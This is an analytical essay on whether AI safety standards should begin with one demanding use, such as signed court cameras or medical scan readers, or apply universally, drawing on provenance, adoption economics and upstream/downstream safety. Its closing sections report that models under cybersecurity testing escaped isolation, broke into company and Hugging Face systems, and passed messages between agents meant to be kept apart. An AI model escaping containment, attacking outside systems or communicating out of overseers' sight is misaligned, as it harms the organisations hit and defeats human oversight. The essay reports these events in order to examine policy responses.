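# Building AI safety standards from narrow high-stakes uses or for universal coverage

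## What it means to build a standard around one use

AI safety standards set agreed requirements or test methods for artificial intelligence systems. Their writers have to decide early how much to cover. In a narrow-first strategy, they write for one demanding use, such as photographs presented in court, and extend the standard to other uses later. They can instead aim for universal coverage, so that the standard applies to every system, model or item of content of a given kind, however people use it.

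### Who writes standards, and what gives them force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Roberts and Ziosi adopt that definition in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* and count ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union as the world's three principal standards bodies. Companies and consortia write standards too. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) recount in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that Adobe released the PDF format on its own in 1993 and submitted it to ISO only in 2007.

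A standard does not bind anyone by itself. The World Trade Organization rules reproduced in a handbook by ANSI (2022), the American national standards body, define a standard as a document with which compliance is voluntary, and call a mandatory one a technical regulation. Any binding force has to come from outside the standard, usually from one or more of four sources.

Law is the most direct way to get a standard followed. A legislature can require the standard or reward those who follow it. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares American state laws that take different approaches. Texas gives companies that follow a recognised AI risk-management framework an affirmative defence, while California asks developers of the most advanced models only to disclose whether and how far they use such standards.

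Procurement standards influence vendors by limiting what a buyer can use. US federal agencies may protect data only with encryption modules that have been validated against a standard called FIPS 140. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats data encrypted any other way as unprotected plain text. Vendors therefore have to meet the standard only if they want government customers.

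Fire insurance underwriters founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still feed American building law. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the codes have no legal force until a state or town adopts them, but nearly all do because insurers grade each community on enforcement and set prices accordingly. Similar pressure from insurers is mostly missing for AI. State commissioners have approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, and CSIS attributes much of this retreat to the lack of accepted practices that insurers could use to price the risk.

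Courts also use standards to judge whether someone took reasonable care, but how much weight standards carry is disputed. Fryc writes that following widely adopted standards can be decisive in most strict-liability cases about AI. Hurwitz and Lu surveyed reported decisions on technology and found that compliance is almost never conclusive, and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Their sample is small, but it shows what judges did, and it fits an old rule that following industry custom does not by itself prove reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held tugboat owners negligent for carrying no radio receivers, although the trade had no custom of carrying them. More recently, in a suit over a fatal crash, a judge let Tesla cite an industry standard that grades levels of driving automation, but the jury still ordered the company to pay more than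 $240 million.

### What a standard attaches to

A standard can attach to a use, a product, a model, or all content of a kind. For example, a standard for photographs offered as evidence attaches to a use and applies whatever device took them. A standard for cameras attaches to a product. A standard for an image generator attaches to a model and covers every app built on it. A rule that all generated images carry a label attaches to content and applies wherever people copy the images.

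The choice matters because each of these puts the duty on someone with different knowledge. The lawyer offering a photograph knows exactly what it is supposed to prove. The developer of a general-purpose model, one that people can put to many uses its developer did not specify, knows almost nothing about the setting. This is a drawback of regulating the model, but there is also a reason to do so, because the developer controls flaws that nobody downstream can easily fix. Roberts and Ziosi note that biases inside such a model recur in every system built on it.

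Lawmakers face a similar choice between horizontal rules, which apply across all sectors, and vertical rules, which cover one sector or one kind of use. *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) uses the European Union's AI Act as its example of a law that leans horizontal and China's regulation of recommendation algorithms as its example of a vertical one. The Chinese regulation includes duties on price discrimination and delivery drivers' workloads that would make no sense for a system that generates video.

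Four more terms describe how a maker shows that a product is good enough. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) use an office delivery robot as a running example in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, and the robot illustrates three of these terms.

The robot's **intended use** is the purpose, users and conditions its maker says it is fit for. This robot is meant to carry small packages around an office, with a person to load and unload them.

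A system's **operating domain** is the range of conditions in which its maker has designed it to work and shown that it does. The evidence of safety applies only within that domain. For road vehicles, the usual term is operational design domain. The description has to be detailed. For example, it must specify what doors are made of as well as list them, because some sensors cannot detect a door made of translucent material.

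A **safety case** is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The robot's maker would argue that the design deals with every hazardous situation that could arise in the office and, separately, that the robot stays safe enough if it strays outside its domain. Hawkins and colleagues take a definition of "sufficiently safe" as given and leave it to others to supply, because it depends on ethics, law and how people perceive the risk, all of which vary between fields.

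**Conformity assessment** means checking that a product meets a standard, and either the maker or an outside body can do it. The US International Trade Administration lists laboratory testing and certification among its forms. One example, for images, is the programme run by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit that maintains an open standard for signed records of where a file came from. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), 54 products from 31 companies had passed by May 2026, eleven months after the programme opened. Other makers may still declare that their own products meet the specification, in which case C2PA advises buyers to ask for a demonstration.

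### Signed records, watermarks and detectors

Content provenance is a record of where a file came from and how it was changed. In the C2PA system, known to the public as Content Credentials, a camera or program attaches this record to the file and signs it cryptographically. If anyone later alters the record or the picture, the signature no longer matches. The record can be quite detailed, but it is easy to remove, for example by taking a screenshot.

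A watermark is a signal hidden in the content itself, for instance in tiny changes to pixels, that software can recognise. It is meant to survive a screenshot, but it carries little information, and a skilled attacker can remove or forge it.

After-the-fact detection needs no help from whoever made the file. A detector looks for traces that AI generation tends to leave and estimates whether the content is synthetic. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) guess that proprietary detectors are about 95 percent accurate when the generator is known and nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research that put the precision of off-the-shelf detectors below 70 percent on hard test sets.

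The three overlap in practice. A watermark is useless without software to find it, and it can point back to a signed record that someone has stripped from the file. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which sorts these techniques into tracking and detection, concludes that the value of each depends on the use and the context. That is a reason to ask what a mark is for before asking how many files should carry one.

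### A camera for the courts and a label for the internet

Suppose a standards body writes a signing standard for cameras whose pictures go to court. Each camera holds a secret key and uses it to sign each picture at capture, and the police forces that buy the cameras keep the signed originals. A universal rule would instead require every generated image on the internet to carry a label. Such a rule would be close to existing law. The EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in machine-readable form, and China and South Korea also have labelling requirements.

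Only the manufacturer, the officer with the camera, and whoever stores the file have to comply with the court standard, and all of them want the court to accept the picture. The labelling rule has to apply to every provider of an image generator, including those whose customers want unlabelled fakes. Young and colleagues expect that malicious content from open-source models will carry no disclosure. Platforms also have to cooperate, since a label is useless if it disappears on upload. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect standard provenance data and, where technically feasible, to keep it.

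(A rule about cameras is not narrow just because it is about cameras. California will also require makers of recording devices produced for sale in the state from 2028 to offer users the option of embedding provenance data. That rule attaches to a product and covers holiday snaps along with evidence.)

The two also fail in different ways. For the court camera, the worst outcome is a false picture with a valid signature, because the signature may lead a jury to believe the picture. A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the file since the camera signed it, but the recorded information may have been inaccurate to begin with. For example, the camera may have been pointing at a screen. Young and colleagues argue that an ordinary camera with no internet connection cannot give high-confidence results, because on most such devices the owner can replace or modify the software that does the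 signing. Their remedy is a secure enclave, a protected area of the hardware that the owner cannot tamper with. A court standard could require one, which would raise the price of the cameras, but only for a few buyers.

The labelling rule fails whenever a generated image circulates without a label or a real photograph acquires one. Young and colleagues call deliberate versions of this "reversal" attacks. California's law requires marks that are "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as that is technically feasible. But Young and colleagues say that novices can already remove visible marks, and that sophisticated attackers can remove even the best hidden ones. Because some failures are unavoidable, a regulator would have to judge the rule by rates, such as the share of generated images that still carry a label after a week online, but rates are less useful to a court because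 one bad picture can decide a case.

An outside body tests the court camera before anyone buys it, and later the opposing side's expert can spend days on a single file before a judge hears the result. On the internet, software does nearly all the checking, in bulk, leaving the last step to a viewer who is scrolling past. According to C2PA's guidance, most people will not yet know what its icon means. Regulators can punish a provider afterwards (the AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher), but they do not look at individual pictures.

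The largest difference is in what a missing mark means. C2PA says the result "No Content Credentials found" means either that the file did not come from a conforming tool or that someone stripped the credentials in handling. In a police force where every issued camera signs its pictures, a lawyer can find out which happened by asking for the original, checking the camera's serial number and questioning the officer. A stranger looking at a picture online can do none of this. C2PA's advice to treat files without credentials cautiously is sensible for an evidence room, but applied to the whole internet it would throw suspicion on every honest photograph from a camera that does not sign, which is what Young and colleagues worry about.

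The two marks also identify opposite kinds of picture, since the camera's signature is for captured pictures and the internet label is for generated ones. A picture without the signature is merely unproven, but a picture without the label looks real, which is what a forger wants. How much a missing label should count as evidence that a picture is real depends on how many generated images carry one.

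### Two claims about narrow standards

People who favour starting with one use may mean that a narrow standard is good for that use, or that it is a good first step towards wider ones. These claims need different evidence, but the arguments for them tend to get mixed up.

The court camera supports the claim about its own use if fewer false pictures reach juries and judges do not start throwing out genuine ones, even if no other field ever copies it. The most likely reasons for its success are that there are only a handful of manufacturers, the buyer can insist on expensive hardware, and an opponent is paid to find the flaw. These are features of courts and police procurement, and most of them are absent on a social media platform, so the better the standard fits the courtroom, the less we may be able to learn from its success there about other places.

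The claim about first steps requires that some part of the standard can be applied to other uses of AI. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan give the example of China's regulation of recommendation algorithms, which created a registry where developers must file information about their systems. China's later regulation of generated content used the same registry. The two suggest that such narrow rules could become building blocks for a comprehensive regime, as earlier internet rules did for China's Cybersecurity Law, but warn that until then the likely result is a patchwork that is expensive to comply with. A registry is easy to reuse, though, because collecting information works much the same way whatever the algorithm does.

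Signed provenance is a harder case, and Content Credentials illustrate some of the difficulty. Young and colleagues trace them back to a Microsoft project for certifying that news from a trusted source had reached the reader unaltered. The same format is now also used to disclose that an image came from an AI model. The format was adapted without much trouble, but its reliability did not automatically carry over. Young and colleagues find that a record signed on a secure server deserves much more trust than one signed on a personal computer whose owner controls the software, although both may use the same file format and have valid signatures. The reverse could happen to the court camera. If judges ignored its signatures as unhelpful while newspapers adopted the format for their own photographers, the standard would have failed at its original use but still been a useful first step.

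## The case for starting with one demanding use

The argument for starting narrow has five premises. First, harm depends on the setting, so a standard can specify safety only for a particular use. Second, a defined use makes it possible to set measurable pass marks. Third, demanding uses already have an authority, a liable party and a buyer who will pay. Fourth, a small group can adopt a standard completely. Fifth, people can extend what they learn from one use to others. The first four support the claim that a narrow standard is good for its own use, but only the fifth supports treating it as a first step towards wider coverage. Few people who defend one of these premises hold all five.

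### Safety depends on the setting

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) state this view most bluntly in *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about a model's safety are meaningless without a specified context. Their main example is phishing. An email urging its reader to open an attachment before a deadline is an ordinary email. The harm is in the attachment, which the model writing the email has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. They would therefore put most defences where attackers use the output, for example in email scanners.

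Narayanan and Kapoor make this claim mainly about misuse and think it applies "less strongly" to accidents. They also accept that some content, such as AI-generated child abuse imagery, is harmful regardless of how people use it. They first listed nonconsensual intimate images as another exception, but dropped it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the person consented. The phishing example also assumes a model that only writes text. An agent that also builds the web page behind the link has much more information about the scheme.

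A standard for medical scans mostly addresses accidents, so it needs support from elsewhere, and system safety engineering provides some. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) cites the international guide for writers of safety standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that society does not tolerate. Singhal also cites the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that safety emerges from a whole system, including its operators, not from any single component. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) applies Leveson's work to AI and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

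In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, David Manheim uses a metal rod as an example. Engineers can test whether the rod bears a given load for a given time, and it may pass in one temperature range but fail in another. Manheim thinks that verifying a model's safety is meaningless without a comparable standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that the model is sometimes the right place to intervene, and that blanket statements either way do not help. A good reason to intervene there is that flaws in a model recur in the systems built on it, as Singhal accepts despite otherwise siding with Leveson. Applying a hospital standard might expose such a flaw in hospitals but leave it in place everywhere else. A commenter on Manheim's essay adds that testers showed GPT-4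 was unlikely to fail in certain dangerous ways inside any system that was not already dangerous. Such findings apply across settings, because a model that lacks an ability in a clinic also lacks it in a courtroom.

I think these objections defeat the strong version of the premise but not the version the argument needs. A rule about models can exclude some failures, but it cannot settle whether a 3 percent error rate is acceptable, because that depends on how the errors affect people.

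### A defined use allows a pass mark

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, point out that the Act gives no metrics or thresholds for either, because it covers every sector and leaves the detail to standards. They argue that the standards then planned were also too general to supply that detail.

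They argue that calling a system "robust" is incomplete without specifying which aspect of performance must stay stable, and against what changes. Both depend on the use. A filter that picks videos for children should let almost nothing harmful through, even if it also blocks many harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept many false alarms. The two systems could have the same overall accuracy, but a single threshold would suit at most one of them.

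Tamponi and colleagues then compare two published studies of systems designed to detect disease in medical images. The first system was designed to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides. Its developers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack, which are small changes made to an image to cause a wrong answer, each at three strengths. The second was designed to detect signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on patients from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested whether it still worked on patients in the United States. Both teams measured the change in AUROC, a score for how well a system separates diseased images from healthy ones, but almost everything else about their tests differed.

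The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because the kidney team also trained on one collection of slides and tested on another. A hospital buying either system would presumably want both kinds of test, and some of the difference comes from what each team chose to study. But the example shows that even "AI that reads medical images" is too broad a category for one robustness test.

Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, compare AI standards with a finished standard, the European Commission's specification for tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. It specifies the number of experiments, the metrics to record, the thresholds to exceed and whether experts or laypeople should administer the test. AI standards are far less developed. When the Commission's research centre assessed eight promising ones, it rated the maturity and detail of all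 eight as middling or poor.

The detail about laypeople matters because it brings part of the setting into the test. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that accuracy or robustness scores describe a component, while accidents come from the system in use. The AUROC figures in the two medical studies are such scores. Even a narrow standard could have this flaw if it set a precise pass mark for the classifier but didn't require any check of what radiologists do with its answers.

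One objection is that knowing how a system will be used is not always enough to set a numerical threshold. Pouget and Zuhdi report that European standards bodies are reluctant to set thresholds for risks to fundamental rights because they feel they lack the expertise and authority. How much disparity between men and women is acceptable in software that scores job applicants is a political question, even if the software is narrowly defined. Pouget and Zuhdi suggest that the European Commission could decide, for instance by investigating any consistent 20 percent disparity in job evaluations and setting a much lower figure for access to medical care. Their proposal addresses who should choose the thresholds, and it implies that each use needs its own. The practical lesson for someone starting narrow is to begin with a use where people already agree on what counts as harm.

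The other objection is that narrow standards are hard to maintain. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, expect testing standards to be "highly application- or domain-specific", since automated driving and medical diagnosis need very different tests. But they warn that detailed specifications go out of date faster and are harder to maintain centrally. Standards usually take about three years to write and often more than five to update, according to Pouget and Zuhdi. If two kinds of medical image need separate tests, covering all of medicine could take hundreds of documents. Tamponi and colleagues propose shared general standards with domain-specific ones beneath them, plus a repository of methods that people can update between official revisions. A standards body that covers only one use can probably keep its standard current, but it will face the same burden when it tries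 to extend the standard to other uses.

### Someone is already in charge

A new standard needs someone to enforce it, and demanding uses often already have someone who can. *The Factory Gate Fallacy* (2026), an essay by a cybersecurity practitioner, collects examples. In 2011, US bank supervisors told banks to manage the risk that their models are wrong, including models built by vendors, and to have independent people challenge them. Airlines must staff their own safety management. For medicines, hospitals and distributors must report side effects, as must the company that sells the drug. The essay's survey is quick and covers industries that have had decades to develop these arrangements, so it gives little evidence of how fast a new field could do the same.

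The buyer also matters, because some buyers have a reason to pay more. A police force does when it buys cameras for court, and a hospital does when its regulator has approved the device.

There is some evidence that an existing authority can act before standards are ready. From 2015 to March 2020, 240 AI-based medical devices obtained the mark that allows their sale in Europe, although no standard covered AI in medical devices. Pouget and Zuhdi explain that most were narrow applications trained on closed, well-defined datasets, so regulators understood the inputs and outputs well enough to judge the devices. This shows the value of a capable regulator, but also that the first demanding use may need a new standard least.

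These institutions also have limits. Regulators who were comfortable with a narrow scan reader may not know how to judge a general-purpose model that does the same job, and their authority usually starts when a product reaches the market. Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that advanced AI can cause serious harm while its developers are still building and testing it, before there is any use to regulate or any hospital or court involved. Defenders of narrow standards should concede this. Korzekwa accepts that rules modelled on product safety may be part of an effective overall approach. A standard for scan readers is no worse because it cannot contain a model in training, but it is not a substitute for rules that can.

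### A small group can adopt completely

Some standards are worth little to the first person who follows them. Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, model the problem. Let $B(x)$ be the benefit to one user when a fraction $x$ of all users has adopted a technology, and let $c$ be the cost of adopting it. They use a curve on which each newcomer adds less than the one before:

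$$B(x) = \ln(1 + Qx), \qquad Q = e^M - 1$$

Here $M$ is the benefit to each user once everyone has joined. Adopting is worthwhile only when $B(x) > c$, which requires $x$ to exceed $(e^c - 1)/(e^M - 1)$. If universal adoption is worth 3 units to each user and joining costs 2, the threshold is about a third of all users. Below that threshold nobody has a reason to join, so a technology that would benefit everyone can remain without any users.

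Early adopters are also at a greater disadvantage because a missing signature is ambiguous. A receiver who accepts unsigned messages loses most of the benefit of signing, and one who rejects them gets no messages from anyone who has not started signing.

A well-coordinated group can avoid both problems if most of what its members exchange stays inside the group. Ozment and Schechter give the example of SSH, a secure way to log in to a remote computer. People mostly used it to reach their own organisation's machines, so an organisation that switched got nearly the full benefit at once, and its administrators could tell everyone when to stop using the old method. Companies likewise bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices. A police force that issues signing cameras to all its officers is in the same position.

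A standard built for one demanding use may not spread beyond the group that first adopts it. Credit card companies required online merchants to use HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, and merchants did. But in 2006 the web had fewer than 300,000 of the certificates HTTPS requires, while .com alone had 40 million registered names. IPsec, a more general form of encryption, became common inside private company networks but did not spread further, because its use there did not benefit anyone outside them. HTTPS did eventually become widespread. *HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Savage and Voelker, 2018) found that it protected most page visits by then, mainly because a minority of popular sites had adopted it. *Measuring HTTPS adoption on the web* (Barnes, King and colleagues, 2017) describes years of outreach, developer tools and browser changes that helped increase adoption.

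A small group can adopt a standard completely, as the merchants did, but complete adoption and spread seem to have different causes. A closed group adopts easily because its members keep the benefits to themselves, which also leaves outsiders little to gain from joining. SSH spread despite this because thousands of organisations each had the same internal problem and could solve it alone.

### What could carry over

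The premise that a standard for one use can be extended to others is the hardest to defend, partly because it conflicts with the premise that safety is a property of a system in its setting. If the second premise is right, passing in one setting is not evidence of safety in another. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that prompts, connected tools and the way people work all shape what a model does, so a change in any of them can change the risk. This is a reason to start with one use, but also a reason to doubt that the resulting standard will apply to others. Expecting it to extend easily means assuming that much of safety does not depend on the setting, which makes it less clear why the standard should start with one use.

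A defender can hold both views by separating the parts of a standard that carry over to new uses from the parts that don't. The two medical imaging studies suggest where to divide them. Measuring performance, disturbing the input and measuring again worked for both tissue slides and X-rays, but the choice of disturbance did not carry over, and neither would the size of an acceptable drop in performance. Mueller and Yoo also want common formats for disclosing a model's training data and known limits, and a common way to report flaws, neither of which depends much on the use. Methods and paperwork can therefore be reused, along with the skills of people who have learned to apply them, but pass marks have to be set again for each use.

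This saves the premise, but if only the general parts carry over, a standards body could write those first. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a case where that happened. IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems, requires more rigour where a failure poses more risk, and the car and medical device industries each adapted that idea for their own standards. The best reply is that nobody yet knows which general methods work for AI, and a use with a clear pass mark is a good place to find out. The strength of that reply depends on how much a standards body can learn from the use it picks.

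### Choosing where to start

Four features make a use a good starting point:

- It happens often enough to learn from. Serious accidents are rare in most fields, so people learn largely from minor failures and near misses, and they need a lot of them.
- People can tell when the system has failed. A biopsy can later show that a scan reader missed a tumour. For many AI tasks there is no stable right answer to check against, which is one of the reasons that *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* gives for why traditional safety cases do not fit AI.
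- An authority is in charge, with the power to demand reports and to withdraw approval.
- The inputs stay much the same, as they did for the early medical devices. The system should stay the same too, which its owner cannot guarantee if an outside developer updates the model underneath.

High stakes do not guarantee that a use is a good place to learn how to write a safety standard. High-stakes uses often come under one authority eventually, but elections still have no single authority. The gravest failures tend to be rare and can be hard to see, since a jury that believed a fake photograph may never find out. High stakes also attract people who manipulate the inputs. Reading routine chest X-rays is a much better place to learn than judging a leaked video in the last week of a campaign, even though the video could do more damage.

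## The case for rules that apply whatever the use

A standards body that begins with AI that reads chest X-rays leaves most other uses of AI without a standard for years. Supporters of universal coverage think this is unacceptable. They argue that sector rules leave gaps between sectors, and that developers can avoid a strict rule by declaring a different intended use. They add that a flaw in a general-purpose model is cheaper to fix once in the model than in thousands of products built on it, and that some dangers arise before anyone deploys the model.

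### Gaps between sectors

A sector regulator has authority only over its own sector. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would be responsible for AI that plans a ship's voyage. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) argue in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that such agencies have neither the legal power nor the capacity to consider risks beyond their domains. They ask what would happen if the booking systems for every form of transport failed in the same way at the same time. The shipping regulator could deal with the ferries, but no regulator would be responsible for the common cause.

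Other uses have no regulator. Someone may ask the same chatbot about a rash, a rental contract and a candidate's voting record in one evening, although the company that offers it does not sell it as a medical device, a legal service or an election guide.

Gaps can also open inside a sector because, as O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan note, overtaxed regulators may lack the capacity to consider a new technology. A general rule lets a government concentrate its limited staff on problems that recur across sectors, such as transparency and robustness. But they say the legislature must be able to keep amending the rule, and the bodies that fill in its details must be able to resist capture by industry. Otherwise, the rule may apply to every use but require very little.

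AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, make the gaps harder to close because one agent can work across many fields. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks ways of making AI more secure, drawing on more than 20 leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. The ten most important include permission and risk-management frameworks for agents and protocols for auditing AI companies. None of these is specific to one sector, partly because the ranking covers security, which every sector needs. Some of the authors also disclose that they work for companies that sell audits or tools for overseeing agents.

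Writing more narrow standards, as their supporters might suggest, can fill gaps that someone has noticed and that matter enough to justify years of committee work. It doesn't help with uses that nobody foresaw.

### Declaring a different use

A product's maker declares its intended use, and so has some control over which rules apply. Suppose a standard sets a demanding pass mark for software that diagnoses tuberculosis. A company whose software would fail could sell it as a teaching aid and leave doctors to find out that it can also diagnose the disease. The developer of a general-purpose model can avoid such rules even more easily, because it can truthfully say that it has no particular use in mind.

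A company gains more by misdescribing its product to avoid a standard when the standard is stricter, and can do so more easily when it is narrower, because more similar descriptions fall outside it. A general rule removes this incentive only if it imposes the same duties on every use. The EU's AI Act sorts applications into tiers of risk, so a company can still gain by describing its product as something in a lower tier. But uniform duties would be too strict for a spelling checker or too lax for software that reads medical scans. Varying the duties by use would avoid this, but the more they vary, the more reason companies have to misdescribe their products.

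Rules about models have a similar problem, because a developer can keep a model in-house. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with Californian and EU law on advanced models in mind, applies its risk processes to models the company has deployed externally. It extends them to internal use only in some cases, for risks from a model circumventing oversight. A company could therefore use a powerful model for its own research and leave many of its risks outside the framework, though the limit may have nothing to do with avoidance.

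The best remedy for misdescription is probably to judge a product by how customers use it. If hospitals started diagnosing patients with a product sold as a teaching aid, a regulator could apply the diagnostic standard to it. This remedy is compatible with narrow standards, but it works only after the sale, and only if someone monitors how the product is used.

### One model, thousands of products

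Fixing a flaw once in a model can cost less than guarding against it in every product that uses the model. Suppose that $n$ products use the model, and that guarding against the flaw costs $c$ in each. A fix by the developer, at cost $F$, is cheaper whenever $F < nc$. With 5,000 products and a cost of £10,000 each, the fix would save money overall if it cost the developer less than £50 million.

This understates the advantage, because many product makers will never find the flaw and others cannot repair it. Some safeguards need access that only the company running the model has. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that begins with detectors inspecting the model's internal activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the model. A clinic that rents the model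 over the internet could not install such detectors.

A product maker might instead use another model to check the output. McDermid and colleagues warn that two models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations, and that a safeguard adapted from the same underlying model may fail in the same way as the system it guards. Safety engineers call this a common mode failure. A hospital that buys a scan reader and a checking tool from different companies may not know that both run on the same model.

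But the calculation holds only if the behaviour is a flaw in every product. Refusing to describe wounds makes a model better for children's homework but useless to a pathologist writing a court report. The calculation also leaves out the cost of retesting products, since a change to the model may disturb behaviour they relied on. If retesting costs $r$ per product, fixing the flaw at the source saves money only when $F < n(c-r)$. At £4,000 per retest, the limit on $F$ falls from £50 million to £30 million.

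McDermid and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with car parts. ISO 26262, a standard for automotive electronics, lets engineers analyse a part without knowing which vehicle it will go into. One of the three advised on an electric motor that proved hard to analyse this way. A car might have one motor for each wheel, one on the rear axle plus one for each front wheel, or motors at the rear only. Allowing for all of these was more complex than analysing an actual design, and a language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

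### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues distinguish "upstream" safety, the safety of a general-purpose model apart from any particular application, from "downstream" safety, the safety of a system in its context of use. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home, it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so it needs a limit on the force it can apply. In a factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work.

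Upstream work consists mainly of testing what a model can do, paying experts to attack it, and improving it in response. This can establish that a model is able to help with a cyberattack, or how often its safeguards fail, but not whether that failure rate is acceptable. McDermid and colleagues note that engineers in traditional fields may aim for fewer than one unsafe failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to talk models out of their safeguards were succeeding tens of percent of the time. They point out that how bad this is depends on the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks mostly leave out.

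Downstream work starts with a hazard, such as a syringe pump giving the wrong dose. Engineers trace its possible causes and add controls until no single failure can cause it. They can then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable for that pump in that hospital. To do this they need to understand how the system works, but they cannot analyse general-purpose models with their established methods. They also do most of the analysis by hand, which is too slow for the number of applications that now use these models.

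This division supports the main reply from people who favour narrow standards, that testing a model cannot show what counts as harm in a clinic or a courtroom. If a transcription model drops one word in a thousand, it hardly matters in the minutes of a meeting. But in a witness statement the missing word could be "not", and in a dictated prescription it could be the unit of the dose.

To join the two kinds of work, McDermid and colleagues propose that upstream researchers identify the general ways in which a model goes wrong, which they call "deviation classes". One is distributional shift, when a system meets conditions that differ from its training data. Engineers working on a particular product would then ask how each class could show up there. For a self-driving car moving from Germany to France, they would check whether the road signs, their meanings and their sizes are the same, since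 a smaller sign is visible only from closer up. Chemical engineers already work like this when they ask what would happen if a flow stopped, became too strong or contained the wrong substance. McDermid and colleagues admit that extending the method to general-purpose models is speculative. Deviations are much harder to define for a model with no fixed purpose than for a pump, whose intended behaviour is easy to specify.

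They also propose a safety case made of separate modules. One module would contain the developer's evidence about capabilities and safeguards. A module about the model as adapted for one purpose and an argument about the whole system, including the people who oversee it, would both draw on that evidence. An ethical argument would weigh safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. Similarly, they suggest that national AI regulators take charge of direct uses of general-purpose models and of risks that cross sectors. The national regulators would also advise the sector regulators, who would report wider problems back to them.

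The reply about clinics and courtrooms is correct, but it rebuts some arguments for general rules better than others. It rebuts much of the case for fixing flaws at the source, because a developer can safely remove only behaviors that count as failures in every use. It does little to rebut the argument about gaps, because a well-written standard for clinics does not help someone harmed where no standard exists. It does not rebut the avoidance argument at all, because a company that passes off a diagnostic tool as a teaching aid avoids both the clinic's tests and its definition of harm.

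### Harm before deployment

In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of its models' cybersecurity skills when the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that the models were running with reduced safeguards so the company could test the full extent of the risk, but that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that the main model involved was a research model OpenAI did not plan to release.

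OpenAI investigated the incident with help from the security company CrowdStrike, and the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own reports. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI found that agents it had meant to keep apart had been exchanging messages through an internal service. The company called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached real organisations during tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

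No medical, court or election standard would have applied to any of these incidents, because none involved a patient, judge or voter. The main model in the OpenAI case was never intended for customers at all. Korzekwa argued in 2023 that advanced AI could do serious harm while its developers were still building and testing it, but at the time this was mostly a prediction. The narrow-first reply fails here too, because breaking into another company's computers is harmful in any context, and nobody needs to consult a clinic or a court to recognise that.

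The incidents are weaker evidence that a general rule would have prevented them, because a rule can cover every use of a model and still start too late in the model's development. OpenAI's 2025 *Preparedness Framework* already applied to its models whatever their use, but it required safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", only for models that reached its highest threshold, Critical. Before July, OpenAI's monitoring concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. In August, OpenAI said that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework. It had paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold.

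### Policy aimed at models

Developers have made several proposals that address models directly. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

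In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, use by the company's own staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model can move to the next stage only after a review of the model and its safeguards, and that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is not good enough. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust training alone to prevent harm.

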